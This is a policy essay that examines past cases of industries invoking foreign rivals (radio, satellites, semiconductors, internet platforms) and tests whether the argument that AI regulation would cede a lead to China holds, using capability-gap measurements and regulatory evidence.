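At the end of the First World War, General Electric owned the Alexanderson alternator, the best long-distance radio transmitter available. Its keenest customer, the British Marconi company, offered about $3 million for 24 transmitters and later another $1 million towards development costs, in return for exclusive use of the machine, according to *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963). Marconi's American subsidiary already carried nearly all commercial wireless traffic in the United States, and British companies dominated the undersea telegraph cables.

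On 7 and 8 April 1919, Rear Admiral William Bullard, the US Navy's director of communications, and Commander Stanford Hooper, a radio specialist, met General Electric's directors in New York. Bullard argued that the sale would give Britain a monopoly of world communications. He also told Owen Young, one of the directors, that President Wilson wanted an American-controlled radio company. Hooper recalled in the magazine Radio Broadcast that Young came to think the sale would be "unpatriotic". It is uncertain what Wilson said, because accounts of the meetings differ and nobody examined his part until 1929, after both he and Bullard had died.

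The directors gave up the sale, which left them with a machine that had cost over $1 million to develop and had no ready buyer. Young was willing to start a radio company that would use it, but he thought the company would fail without a government charter granting it a monopoly. Navy officers helped draft one. Under the draft, the Navy would urge Congress to grant the monopoly, and a senior naval officer would sit in on board meetings. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels would not sign it because he worried about creating a private monopoly and still hoped the government would own the country's radio stations.

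General Electric went ahead without the charter. It bought out the British shareholders in American Marconi, who feared that Congress might legislate against them anyway. It set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in October 1919. RCA's articles allowed only American citizens to be directors and limited foreigners to 20 percent of the voting shares. Bullard attended board meetings as the government's representative.

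The Federal Communications Commission's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941) also attributes RCA's creation to a patent problem unrelated to Britain: no manufacturer could build a modern radio without using others' patents. During the war the government had let its suppliers use each other's inventions, but that arrangement was ending. RCA became the centre of a patent pool, which the telephone company AT&T joined in 1920 and Westinghouse in 1921. General Electric and Westinghouse made the receiving sets, RCA had the sole right to sell them, and AT&T had the sole right to make and sell broadcasting transmitters.

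Westinghouse had first tried to compete by buying a rival radio company and sending its president to Europe to find partners, but Young had already signed them up for RCA. Westinghouse then acquired patents valuable enough to bargain with, and RCA gave it shares and 40 percent of the manufacturing.

The Navy soon had reason to regret its support. RCA refused to sell vacuum tubes to competing communications companies or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or maintenance service. In December 1920 Hooper complained to Young that several people at RCA were bent on a monopoly. RCA also turned down a deal to license more than 140 Navy patents in exchange for the Navy's use of RCA's own.

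In 1921 RCA earned more from sending messages across the oceans ($2.1 million) than from sales ($1.5 million). By 1924 its sales had reached about $50 million, because Americans had begun buying radio sets to listen to broadcasts. Officials had encouraged the patent pool to protect international communications, but RCA used it to control a domestic consumer product, where British competition hardly mattered.

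Independent manufacturers complained, and the Federal Trade Commission reported that RCA had a virtual monopoly, according to Time's *A Radio Monopoly?*. General Electric's president, Gerard Swope, replied that his company had been induced to take the lead so that American radio would be free from foreign domination, as *A Short History of Radio* records. The commission dropped a complaint against RCA in 1928. The Justice Department then brought its own case, which ended in a settlement that undid the patent pool after 13 years. The settlement, recorded in U.S. District Court, D. Delaware's *United States v. Radio Corporation of America et al* (1932), required General Electric and Westinghouse to give up their RCA shares and board seats, and barred all three companies, including RCA, from treating the licences in their main patent agreements as exclusive.

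### Satellites and the Soviet Union, 1962

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, but American companies were soon well placed in communications satellites. By mid-1961, AT&T was building one called Telstar, which it would pay NASA to launch, and NASA had hired RCA and Hughes Aircraft to build satellites of different designs.

Presidents made more of the Soviet threat than the companies did. Grosselin, in the Space Force Journal, argues that the Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson administrations used these satellites to compete with Moscow by putting cooperation with other countries ahead of quick profits. The administrations were particularly interested in newly independent countries, which could join the space age by investing in an American system and building ground stations for it.

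Congress fought over who would own the American part of that system. Senator Robert Kerr wanted to limit ownership to communications companies, of which AT&T was by far the largest. Senators Wayne Morse and Estes Kefauver and Representative Emanuel Celler wanted the government to own it, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation*. A telecommunications union and Lee Loevinger, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, sided with them. Kefauver led a filibuster in the Senate. In *Interview with Bernard Fensterwald* (Seavey, 1985), the staff director of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee remembered antitrust as the major issue.

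Supporters of a private company broke the filibuster, and the president signed the Communications Satellite Act on 31 August. Kennedy (1962), in *Remarks Upon Signing the Communications Satellite Act*, said that the system would serve the needs of the United States and other countries and contribute to world peace. The act authorised a private company, Comsat. Communications companies could own up to half its shares, and the public could buy the rest. The president appointed three of its 15 directors. Congress also required Comsat to maintain and strengthen competition and to obey antitrust law, conditions that RCA's founders had never faced.

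Comsat, which would run an international satellite network, raised $200 million in 1964. AT&T lost the chance to run its own such network but bought the largest stake in Comsat, about 29 percent. Comsat chose a Hughes design over AT&T's for its first satellite. Those who had wanted public ownership got three board seats and a set of legal conditions.

In August 1964 the United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded Intelsat, a consortium that jointly owned its communications satellites. Members contributed money and held shares roughly in proportion to their expected use. Comsat represented the United States, managed the system and at first held about 61 percent, enough to outvote everyone else on ordinary matters. Its share fell as more countries joined, and permanent agreements in 1973 reduced its control. The Soviet Union stayed out and organised a smaller network, Intersputnik,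 with its allies. Some proposals for an international AI project now use Intelsat as a model.

The Soviet threat was only part of the case for a single network. A telephone system is worth more to each member the more countries it reaches, and in the 1960s few routes had enough traffic to support competing satellites. When traffic grew, the case for a single network weakened. Pelton (2025), who worked for both Comsat and Intelsat, describes how deregulation in the 1980s opened the market to competitors. In 1962 Congress had allowed additional systems if the national interest required them, and in 1984 President Reagan determined that it did.

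### Semiconductors and Japan, 1984 to 1996

American chipmakers had the strongest claim to be losing to a foreign rival. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later told a National Academies symposium about what his colleague Andy Grove called "X curves", graphs in which a falling line for America crossed a rising line for Japan. In the 1970s the Japanese government had organised joint research among the country's chip companies. American executives said their companies could not safely collaborate in the same way because a competitor might sue them under antitrust law.

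Congress responded with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. Courts could no longer treat joint research as automatically illegal and had to weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. Companies that told the government about a joint project would owe a successful plaintiff only actual damages, rather than triple damages. The act applied to every industry, but it did not cover joint production until Congress added it in 1993, and it did not protect companies that fixed prices.

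Three years later the chipmakers also asked for federal money to help pay for Sematech, a consortium that would develop better chip manufacturing methods and test them on a pilot production line. The Congressional Budget Office assessed the plan before Congress voted. Its report, *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (Webre 1987), put the cost at $1.5 billion over six years, of which the federal government would pay about $600 million. Only American-owned chipmakers and equipment makers could join. Members would get the results first, and others could license them later.

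Webre thought supporters had to show a benefit to the public, not just to the companies, and considered three: national security, gains to the whole chip industry, and gains to the wider economy. The security case was that the United States relied on having fewer but more advanced weapons than the Soviet Union, and military planners did not want to depend on foreign chips. But Webre pointed out that Sematech could not make military orders profitable for its members. He expected larger benefits from the spread of knowledge. A better manufacturing method is easy to copy, so each company has too little reason to pay for developing one, and this would have been true even if Japan had made no chips. Sematech's budget would raise American spending on this kind of research by about a third.

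Sematech began with 14 members, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments. They paid dues based on their chip sales, and the Pentagon contributed about $100 million a year. The government took no shares in return. When the Commerce Department decides the size of a chip subsidy, it now considers whether the company will provide equity, according to GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026).

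American companies regained the largest share of the world chip market in the early 1990s. Sematech's supporters gave it some of the credit, though how much it deserves is unclear. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* notes that the government also adopted major trade measures in that period, including a 1986 agreement in which Japan promised to stop selling chips below cost. American firms were also strong in microprocessors, while South Korean companies were taking the market for memory chips from Japan. One of Sematech's larger bets failed when GCA, an American lithography machine maker it had supported, closed in 1993.

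The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that membership in Sematech led companies to cut their own research spending by about $300 million. They thought members were probably sharing work that each would otherwise have done separately. If so, Sematech made research more efficient, but its members might have paid for it without a subsidy. The consortium did carry on without one. Its board decided in 1994 to stop seeking federal money, and the funding ended after 1996. Sematech began admitting foreign companies later in the decade.

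Smaller American chipmakers gained less. T.J. Rodgers, who ran Cypress Semiconductor, attacked Sematech as a subsidised club that gave big companies early access to new equipment. Three of the original members had left by 1993.

### Internet platforms and China, 2018 to 2022

By 2018 Facebook had two billion users and was in no danger of losing its home market to a Chinese company. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate on 10 April, Senator Dan Sullivan asked whether Facebook was too powerful. According to the U.S. Congress transcript, Zuckerberg replied that most of its users lived abroad and that Americans should be proud of this. He also called Chinese internet companies "a real strategic and competitive threat".

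A photographer captured the notes Zuckerberg had brought, which the AI Now Institute quotes. His prepared answer to a question about breaking up Facebook was that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". But when Sullivan asked about regulation and break-ups, Zuckerberg left that line out. He said he did not think all regulation was bad, and that a large company could cope with new rules more easily than a small one.

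Mark Zuckerberg told senators that strict consent rules for facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* argued that this was an odd point to make at a privacy hearing, because Chinese facial recognition companies owed much of their success to a government that used the technology to watch its citizens. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's second-in-command, also cited China when discussing break-ups of technology companies, warning that nobody was going to break up the Chinese ones.

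The argument became more important in 2021, when the House Judiciary Committee approved six antitrust bills, one of which could have forced the largest platforms to sell parts of their business. In September, twelve former security officials with industry ties responded with a letter asking Congress to study the effects on national security before going further, according to Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021). The signatories included Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, and Dan Coats, a former director of national intelligence. They supported some government action, and praised a $200 billion package of spending to compete with China.

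David Cicilline, the Democrat who chaired the antitrust subcommittee, answered that competition drives innovation and that too little of it was itself a threat to security. In October, the American Economic Liberties Project (2021) published a letter objecting to the treatment of domestic monopolists as "national champions", the same policy that the former officials had criticised in China.

Congress then concentrated on two bills that would not have broken up any company. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products over competitors', and the Open App Markets Act would have loosened Apple's and Google's control over phone apps. The security warnings continued anyway. In 2022 Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, John Ratcliffe, a former director of national intelligence, and a former White House aide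 told congressional leaders that the bills would leave the industry "vulnerable to the CCP". They did not mention that the lobby group CCIA was paying O'Brien's consulting firm. *Intelligence Officials Secretly Paid by Big Tech to Fight Antitrust Reforms* (Fang, 2024) cites tax records showing payments of at least $1,012,500.

Other former officials published an open letter that April. The industry group TechNet promoted it by stressing the companies' work against Russian disinformation and cyberattacks. Russia had invaded Ukraine two months earlier, so the concern may well have been sincere. Still, the industry's allies could cite a different foreign threat while making the same request. The Washington Examiner's *National security bigwigs split over bills targeting Amazon, Apple, and Google* (2022) reported that former security officials were divided over the bills. The conservative Heritage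 Foundation's *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring* described the warnings as a way to steer the debate away from the content of the bills.

Both bills passed their committees with bipartisan support, but neither got a floor vote in the House or Senate, according to The Hill's *Big Tech bills left out of sweeping government spending bill*. Congress passed only two smaller antitrust measures that December. The platforms kept their business models, and app developers continued to pay commissions of up to 30 percent.

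It is unclear how much the warnings about China contributed to the main bill's failure, because the companies opposing it made several arguments at once and spent heavily on lobbying. CCIA (2022) listed national security first among the reasons the bill failed, ahead of privacy, content moderation and inflation, and maintained that the sponsors never had the 60 Senate votes they needed. The American Prospect (2023) reported that lawmakers generally believed they did have the votes, and blamed Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, for delaying until time ran out. According to Edgerton and Birnbaum (2022), the companies and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying since 2021 as they tried to stop the bill.

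### Why the platforms wanted no new body

| Industry and rival | Who raised the threat | What they asked for | What the government did | Who gained | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, Britain | Navy officers | An American company in place of a sale to Marconi | Encouraged RCA, but never granted its charter | General Electric; later AT&T and Westinghouse | British Marconi; independent manufacturers |
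| Satellites, Soviet Union | Presidents and their officials | A global system under American leadership | Chartered Comsat and helped found Intelsat | Communications companies; Hughes; Intelsat's members | Supporters of public ownership |
| Semiconductors, Japan | Chipmakers and military planners | Freedom to do joint research; public money | Relaxed antitrust law; paid much of Sematech's costs | Sematech's members | Some smaller chipmakers; foreign firms, at first |
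| Internet platforms, China | The platforms and former officials | No break-up and no new antitrust rules | Passed neither of the two main bills | Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta | App developers; competing sellers |

The American chipmakers had an obvious reason to join forces because they were losing. Fear that the country would fall behind was enough to prompt the creation of RCA and Comsat, even though the leading American company was doing well in each case. General Electric had the best transmitter in the world when it founded RCA, and AT&T was ahead of most of its competitors when Congress created Comsat.

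The need for public money does not explain all three joint bodies either. Sematech depended on it for years. Comsat raised its capital from investors, though it benefited from NASA-funded research. RCA received no subsidy, and Young wanted a legal monopoly. The companies behind all three needed something they could not get alone, such as each other's patents, access to foreign networks or protection from lawsuits. Google and Facebook already had what they needed and wanted the government to leave them as they were.

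The best explanation for why companies supported or opposed a new body is whether they expected a good position in it. General Electric controlled RCA at the start, AT&T and other carriers could own half of Comsat, and the chipmakers ran Sematech. Westinghouse is the clearest example, because it competed with RCA and then joined once it had shares and a fixed portion of the manufacturing. The antitrust bills gave the platforms no such body to join and nothing in exchange for what they would lose.

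The companies' alternatives also mattered. In radio and satellites, powerful officials wanted the government to own the whole system, so businesses found a private company with a few public directors or observers an attractive compromise. The platforms, by contrast, could hope to defeat the bills without conceding anything.

In all four industries, invoking a foreign rival helped protect American companies from competition at home, whether they were pooling their work or avoiding a breakup. Congress guarded against this in 1962 by requiring Comsat to obey antitrust law, and in 1984 by relaxing that law only for joint research. RCA faced no such limits at the start, and it later caused the most trouble.

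Four cases are too few to distinguish reliably between these explanations, and in all four the companies got much of what they wanted. Other industries have surely warned of a foreign rival and received nothing. The three joint bodies also came before the platforms, so a change in American politics could explain part of the difference.

Unlike most of these industries, American AI companies lead their rival, as the platforms did. The best Chinese models are some months behind. The leader has the least to gain from sharing its work. Frontier developers also resemble the chipmakers of 1987, because they need enormous amounts of capital and equipment and have asked the government for help with both.

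AI developers would also have more to give up than the companies in these earlier ventures. AT&T kept its telephone business when it bought into Comsat, and Sematech's members shared manufacturing methods but still competed to design and sell chips. A single AI project would take over the models, which are the main product of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. A consortium for safety testing or data centre security would be much closer to Sematech, because its members could still compete on their models.

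## Whether the argument's premises about China and regulation hold

The race argument justifies rejecting a rule only if its three premises hold: China is racing and close behind, the rule would slow American firms more than Chinese ones, and a Chinese lead would be worse than whatever the rule would prevent.

### What China is aiming for

China's government talks mostly about using AI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and are not trying to reach AGI. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 fits this description, because its main targets are for adoption of new AI devices and agents, at 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Chan says the latest five-year plan gives priority to "embodied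 AI", such as robots, and calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, above all on chips.

In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to developing "general AI". The Chinese term can mean either AGI in the American sense or any general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, so the statement is weak evidence of a plan to build a machine that matches human experts.

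Some Chinese companies are more explicit about pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that this is his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it Alibaba's primary objective in February 2025. These companies have far less money than their American competitors. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, according to Chan, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives private investment as $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure excludes state money, including a new $138 billion national venture fund whose targets include robotics.

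There is no public evidence that Beijing has pooled the country's scarce chips for a single project. Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI train competing models and often publish the weights. A government determined to reach AGI first would have reason to forbid that. Rendall and colleagues likewise see none of the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. A secret project could still exist, but it would need large numbers of the advanced chips that Chinese companies already struggle to get.

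Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*, goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. His conclusion fits the Chinese state better than it fits DeepSeek or Alibaba. It is also compatible with a real race in chips, where Chan thinks Beijing is running a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make the whole supply chain at home.

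### How far behind Chinese models are

American developers have built every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's main estimate of how far Chinese AI trails American AI comes from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading US models, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months.

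CAISI adapted a method from school testing, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, gives the five fields equal weight, and compares the release dates of American and Chinese models with similar ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times DeepSeek's.

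The difference depended heavily on the task. On one mathematics competition, both models scored 96 percent. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers cannot train on its questions. This may partly explain why DeepSeek's model looked better on the tests DeepSeek chose to report.

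The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda and disputes its claim that the gap is widening, because independent measurements show a roughly constant gap. That is a good reason for caution about the trend. But CAISI's estimate of the gap's size, eight months, is close to Epoch's average of seven, and CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results.

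Moonshot released a stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3, on 16 July. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of websites and apps that users see. The ranking came from Arena, where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer.

A week later, British and American government testers published much less flattering results for Kimi K3 on hacking in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models exploited about 20 of them fully enough to run code of their choosing,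 and Kimi K3 exploited none that far. The testers called these results preliminary, and they had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

Many news reports give the gap as a percentage. Stanford's figure was 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave it as about 3 percent.

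These percentages don't convert directly into months. When two models get nearly everything right, the difference between their scores has to be small, even if one is much better at harder work. Abiri reports that the gap on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. By then the best models were close to the maximum score, so part of that fall shows only that the exam had become too easy.

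| Measurement | Gap | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | 7 months on average | An index that combines many tests |
| CAISI, April 2026 | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, some of the tests private |
| Arena, July 2026, as Axios reports | None; Kimi K3 ahead | People's preferences in front-end coding |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Step 17 against step 28.5 of 32 | Kimi K3 in a simulated cyberattack |
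| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | 6 percent | Scores of the best models |
| China Daily, October 2026 | About 3 percent | Performance of the best models |

Another measure compares open models with closed ones, regardless of country. The UK institute put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Most of the best open models are Chinese, so this is some evidence that Chinese developers have gained ground. But CAISI's trend covers only publicly released models. Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public when CAISI tested DeepSeek's model, so the real American lead may have been longer.

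China is therefore close behind the US, by about half a year on broad tests, more in hacking and very little in some kinds of coding. The evidence that it is racing is mixed. Some of its companies say they want AGI, and the state is racing to make chips and to spread AI through the economy, but little suggests a state race to AGI. A lead of about seven months is long enough to allow a few weeks of testing, but the US would lose it if only American developers stopped for a year.

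### What Chinese developers must file and test

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, although David Sacks said that it would obviously not restrain its own companies the way Biden's order had restrained American ones. Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, counts more than half a dozen binding national rules since 2021, beginning with rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes (*Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*).

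The most important Chinese rule, from 2023, requires a company to register a generative model with the government and test it before offering it to the public. The company asks the model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and the model has to answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly". The company must also screen its training data. Later rules require labels on AI-generated content and address psychological harm to users and job losses.

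These requirements slowed Chinese companies at first. Sheehan writes that some waited months for approval and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Abiri reports that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, for roughly six months. Later, Abiri says, most leading models won approval within weeks once companies knew what paperwork to submit, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

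Sheehan points out that China's best models were far behind when the 2023 rule took effect and its companies then largely caught up. He credits this to China's researchers and the engineering strength of companies like Alibaba rather than to regulation, and thinks talent, capital and computing power matter far more than policy. Regulators also helped by issuing narrow rules quickly and leaving many details to technical standards, which companies helped write.

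This is good evidence against the claim that a country cannot regulate AI and still compete. It is weaker evidence about how much the rules slowed Chinese developers, because nobody knows how far they would have got without the rules. The 2023 rule also applies only to products for the public, so a company can train a model, use it internally and start on the next one while it waits for approval. Some American proposals, including Amodei's, would instead cover training and internal use.

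Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor whom Abiri cites, disagrees that the industry is heavily burdened. She argues that Beijing's "strategically lenient" approach may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. She and Sheehan could both be right if Beijing is strict about political speech and relaxed about most other things. Kimi K3 is an example of the relaxed side, since its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks when government testers asked it to. Chinese companies put a lot of effort into compliance, but little of that effort goes toward the dangers that American safety bills address.

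### What testing and disclosure cost American developers

In May 2026, President Trump used the race argument against his own staff's testing plan. Sheehan recounts that Trump cancelled the order for it hours before the signing ceremony, saying "We're leading China" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. The cancelled order would have had the government test new models for 90 days before release, compared with 30 days in the order he signed in June.

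Epoch puts the average lead at seven months, so 90 days is about two fifths of it and 30 days is about a seventh. Trump's worry about the first version was therefore reasonable if the companies would otherwise have released their models immediately. But much of the government's testing could overlap with the companies' own, and work on the next model could continue.

Disclosure rules such as California's SB 53 take up even less time, since they add work for lawyers and safety staff but do not occupy the chips that train models. If such a law cost each of the four largest American technology companies $50 million a year, the total would be only 0.03 percent of the $650 billion they planned to spend in 2026.

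There are few estimates of how much regulation delays frontier AI developers, and the best-known estimates of its cost don't measure delay. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, predicted that the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy about €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the European Commission's cost figures, objected that this estimate applied the costs for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, far too broadly. Even a correct figure for those systems would be little help in estimating how long a frontier model takes to train.

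European rules have delayed products. Meta introduced its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 but in the EU only in March 2025, after a dispute with privacy regulators. Meta kept developing its models in the meantime. The EU's rules also apply to Chinese companies that sell there, so they do not single out American ones.

Abiri argues that well-designed rules can speed innovation up, and offers several examples:

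- IBM said that common standards for recording where data came from cut the time it took to clear outside data for use by 58 percent.
- Financial firms that joined a British "regulatory sandbox", in which they tried out products under supervision, got authorisation 40 percent faster than usual.
- The US Food and Drug Administration reduced its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to 9.9.

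These examples are less helpful than they look. IBM was describing its own internal programme. The British and American regulators became faster than they had been, but their reviews still take longer than no review at all. A review of 9.9 months would also be longer than the average American lead in AI. Abiri acknowledges that bad regulation can be expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

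The second premise mostly fails for testing and disclosure rules. Such rules can slow American companies a little, but the companies have not shown that the delay would be large, and their Chinese competitors already have to register and test their models. The premise is more plausible for a licensing system with no deadline, under which an official could delay a model's release for as long as drug regulators delay new drugs.

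### What a halt to training would do

A halt to training delays the companies that obey it, but the effect on their lead over China depends on how much of China's progress comes from the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people who want to slow AI development should ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation.

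The second part appears to be large. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to make up for a lack of chips. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

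Chan cautions against attributing too much of Chinese laboratories' progress to distillation. He thinks it can improve a model only to a limited extent and that the laboratories are making real innovations of their own, particularly in getting more out of fewer chips. In 2022, as many as half the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese.

Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and stop training for a year. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, they finish the year five months ahead. If half of their progress depends on new American models and chips, they make only six months' progress and finish a month behind. Their progress would slow further as they ran out of things to copy, so the halt might be safer than this suggests. But nobody knows the true share, and a government that overestimated it could lose the lead before discovering the mistake.

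The second premise therefore holds for a halt that binds only American companies, though tighter limits on chips and distillation would weaken it.

### The case for a decisive advantage

Some people think that even a short Chinese lead would be a catastrophe. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call their view the "dominance doctrine" and describe it in three steps:

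1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research. Whoever reaches this point first improves faster than everyone else, so a small lead grows until rivals cannot catch up.
2. The leader uses its AI to develop new weapons, such as coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's forces, or missile defences good enough to defeat a nuclear strike.
3. The leader can then disarm its rivals at little cost, or threaten to, and shut down their AI programmes for good.

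Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that in a fast enough takeoff "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Ó hÉigeartaigh criticizes the race story but accepts that the leading country might at some point be able to keep its advantage indefinitely. On this view, China's present focus on factories is not reassuring.

The first step has become more credible as AI systems have taken on more of the research at leading laboratories. If progress accelerates, a constant seven-month gap means a growing difference in ability.

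But predictions of a runaway lead have not come true so far. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic said that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Anthropic has some of those models, but OpenAI and Google are still close, and Moonshot came within reach in July 2026. AI-driven research may not have gone far enough yet to create a lasting lead, so this is stronger evidence against such a lead today than against one later.

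The later steps are harder to test. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent. Other researchers think spies would soon steal whatever gave the leader its advantage. China could still do serious damage with a lead that wasn't decisive. If it had much better hacking tools than anyone else for a few months, it might get into American power grids or weapons programmes, and could stay there after losing its lead.

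### Abiri's case against giving up safety for speed

Abiri argues that leads in AI don't last long enough to be worth the danger. He points out that the price of using a model at the level of late 2022's ChatGPT fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (fragments of words) in under two years, and that open models have spread. People also carry knowledge abroad, and 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China.

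Although he is right that abilities spread quickly, the United States has stayed ahead on Epoch's index for more than three years. Chinese developers have matched one American model after another, but usually only after American developers had released a better one. That lead is enough for anyone who mainly wants to be first to AGI.

Abiri also objects that winning without safeguards makes a country less safe. In the near term he worries about cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation, and in the medium term about models that help small groups make biological weapons. In the long term he fears that companies will deploy AGI that nobody can control. Rules can reduce these risks by requiring developers to test dangerous models or requiring DNA suppliers to check their orders.

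The main weakness in this argument is that American law does not bind Chinese laboratories. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model. If a dangerous ability reaches an open Chinese model half a year after it appears in an American one, an American rule can delay its spread but cannot prevent it. Still, half a year gives software companies time to fix the flaws that the American model finds. Where Chinese developers copy American models, making the American model safer or better guarded may delay the Chinese one.

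The risk that American rules could reduce most is that an American company loses control of its own AI. If that happened, it would hardly matter that the company had beaten China. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make this point in a paper that Rendall and colleagues quote. Schmidt and Wang had spent years telling Washington that it must not lose to China, but the paper warns that officials in a race might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind.

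Aschenbrenner, like Amodei, argued that the leader can use some of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that the US government would have to want to use the time that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is safe. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. If the government rejected every safety rule to protect the lead, none of that time would go to safety.

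Weighing one rule against a Chinese lead means comparing small changes in risk. Suppose a rule requiring a month of testing makes China two percentage points more likely to be ahead when it matters, and an American model one point less likely to cause a catastrophe. The rule is then worth having if the catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as the Chinese lead. Someone who considers human extinction a real possibility would readily accept that trade. If the testing overlaps with the company's own and delays nothing, China's chance of leading does not rise, and even a small gain in safety justifies the rule.

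The third premise therefore fails for well-designed testing and disclosure rules, because they put so little of the lead at risk. It can still hold for a useless rule, since even a small loss is too much if the rule achieves nothing. For a halt that only American companies observe, whether the premise holds depends mostly on which disaster seems more likely. People who expect the first AGI to obey its makers will fear a Chinese one more than the dangers a halt would prevent. People who expect the first AGI to escape control will want to stop whoever is closest to building it, which at present means the Americans.

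### Whether talk of a race can start one

Rendall and colleagues argue that the race argument could help bring about the threat it describes, a risk that the three premises leave out. They say China may not be racing to superintelligence now, but it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that the race is on and that the winner will rule the world. This risk is a large part of why Ó hÉigeartaigh considers the race story a dangerous fiction.

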